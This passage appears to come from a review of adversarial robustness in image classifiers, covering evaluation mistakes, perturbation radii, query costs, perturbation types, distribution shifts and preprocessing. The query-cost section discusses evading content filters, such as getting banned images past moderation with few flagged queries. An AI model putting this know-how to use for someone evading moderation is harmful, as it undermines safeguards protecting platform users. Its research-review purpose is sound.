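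In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked the same type of model, which combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the model's accuracy was 62% under AutoAttack and 11% under their own attack. Some of the changes resembled the new class but others didn't, so the model's errors can't all be excused as ones a person would also make. An earlier version of their attack changed images by far more than the radius allowed, because they measured each round's change from the previous round's image instead of the original. Fort found the mistake, and Zhang and colleagues now save the final images and check them with a separate program.

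The radius can also be too strict. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, a 2023 review, points out that real attackers don't have to keep their changes imperceptible. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter only needs other people to still recognise it. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people identified photographs larger than CIFAR-10 images with more than 93% accuracy despite an overlay of geometric shapes. The experimenters had chosen that overlay because it fooled some of their models especially often.

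### What does a query cost?

A query count weights every query equally, but the money and time a query takes depend on the system. Queries are cheap, since 10,000 would cost at most $24 at Clarifai's old price. Rate limits can matter more, since 10,000 queries would take more than four days on a platform that allows 2,400 posts a day.

Getting caught may cost more still. A content filter flags an image when it assigns it to a banned class, and repeated flags can lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore measure the cost of an attack as

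cost = total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of two social media platforms, they estimate that c_flagged is 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as c₀.

This can change which attack looks better. Suppose one attack makes 300 queries, 240 of them flagged, and another makes 900, 100 of them flagged. The second makes three times as many queries but has the lower total cost whenever c_flagged is more than about 4.3 times c₀.

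Debenedetti and colleagues tested existing label-only attacks on ImageNet, counting a query as flagged if the classifier returned the original class. At least half of each attack's queries were flagged. HopSkipJump made 3,591 queries to bring the median change down to 8/255, with 50% flagged, and RayS made 328, with 74% flagged. Redesigned versions of the attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but usually more queries overall. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) generalises the idea by designing attacks to minimise a weighted total of flagged and unflagged queries, for any relative weights.

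Square Attack would do worse by this measure. It starts from the original image and stops at the first wrong label, so a filter would flag every query except the last. An image made on a surrogate model might succeed without any flagged queries.

Even the redesigned attacks may not be stealthy enough. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender, even without a detector that looks for sequences of similar images. Debenedetti and colleagues found a commercial nudity detector much harder to evade than the research models. They report their result at a median change of 32 colour levels, which is four times the usual radius and noticeable to people. They suspect that having to submit whole colour levels made the attack harder.

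Few attacks of this kind by criminals are known. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, some of which are academic demonstrations with no malice and no obvious person with a motive to carry them out. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. The scarcity of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because victims may not notice a successful evasion.

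### Larger images

Adversarial images also exist for larger pictures. Square Attack made undefended ImageNet networks misclassify about 95% or more of images at a radius of 4/255, half the usual radius for CIFAR-10. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They generated images that a network assigned to one class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated the number of independent directions in which these images varied. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. On ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 of 150,528.

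If the images that a network classifies as cats with high confidence spread out in almost every direction, most other pictures will have one of these images nearby. But part of that spread may come from the method, because each search started from random noise, which already varies in every direction. Better evidence comes from a comparison of 18 networks, in which the images spread out in fewer directions for the more robust networks.

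None of this shows how robust a particular defence would be on larger images. A developer has to train a new network for those images, and testers have to choose a suitable radius again and measure the network's robustness. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows an ImageNet photograph of a bobsled in which an attack at 16/255 erased the kerb and added faint shapes to the white background.

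### Other kinds of change

Classifiers that resist l-infinity changes are often still vulnerable to other kinds of change. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) ran 32 attacks of five types on networks trained with 100 ImageNet classes. Training against one type sometimes made a network more vulnerable to another. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) concludes that training and testing only with l-infinity changes can make a network seem more robust than it is.

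*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, in a simplified task, robustness to small l-infinity changes unavoidably conflicts with robustness to rotations and small shifts. Each image in this task has one strong clue to its class and many weak ones. A small l-infinity change can reverse the weak clues, so a classifier that resists such changes should rely on the strong one. But a rotation or shift can move the strong clue, and a classifier that ignores every place the strong clue might move to has to rely on the weak ones. Real images offer more kinds of clue, so the conflict may be milder for them.

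*MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including spatial and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. Against the worst case, every model did worse than random guessing. This is a severe standard, and the result may partly reflect the strength of the most extreme settings.

A patch, such as a sticker, can change a small area of an image by any amount. A white 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image affects only 75 of the 3,072 colour values, but it can change them by up to 255 levels. A test at 8/255 excludes changes that large, so protection against patches has to be measured separately.

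### New cameras, places and backgrounds

Natural shifts are changes that no attacker designed, such as unfamiliar backgrounds or viewpoints. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to l-infinity attacks did not imply robustness to natural shifts. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that adversarially trained models lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary models did when tested on ObjectNet, a dataset with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

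Other studies test whether a defended network still resists attacks when the images come from a new source. Their results seem more encouraging, but they answer a different question. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, found that robustness carried over to unseen kinds of image, and they also studied a medical application. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on shifted versions of it. Li and colleagues (2024), in *OODRobustBench*, report that robust accuracy on shifted images can be predicted from robust accuracy on the original ones, and predict that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under such shifts.

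A CIFAR-10 ranking may apply to systems in use better than the percentages in it do. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images without changing their meaning, and the robustness of adversarially trained networks sometimes changed drastically, even after retraining on the altered images.

### Unknown preprocessing

Many services compress or resize an image before classifying it. *MissClick* (2026) measured how such preprocessing affects attacks on models that read a computer screen and decide where to click. The attackers prepared their images without knowing about the preprocessing. Moderate JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the success rate of untargeted attacks from about 75% to about 20% or less, and the success rate of targeted attacks to below 5%. According to *MissClick*, this doesn't establish robustness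 against an attack designed with the preprocessing in mind.

An attacker who queries the service doesn't need to know about the preprocessing, because the returned scores already reflect it. For example, JPEG compression failed to protect Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from NES. Preprocessing therefore probably protects a service better against images made on a surrogate than against an attacker who can query the whole system.
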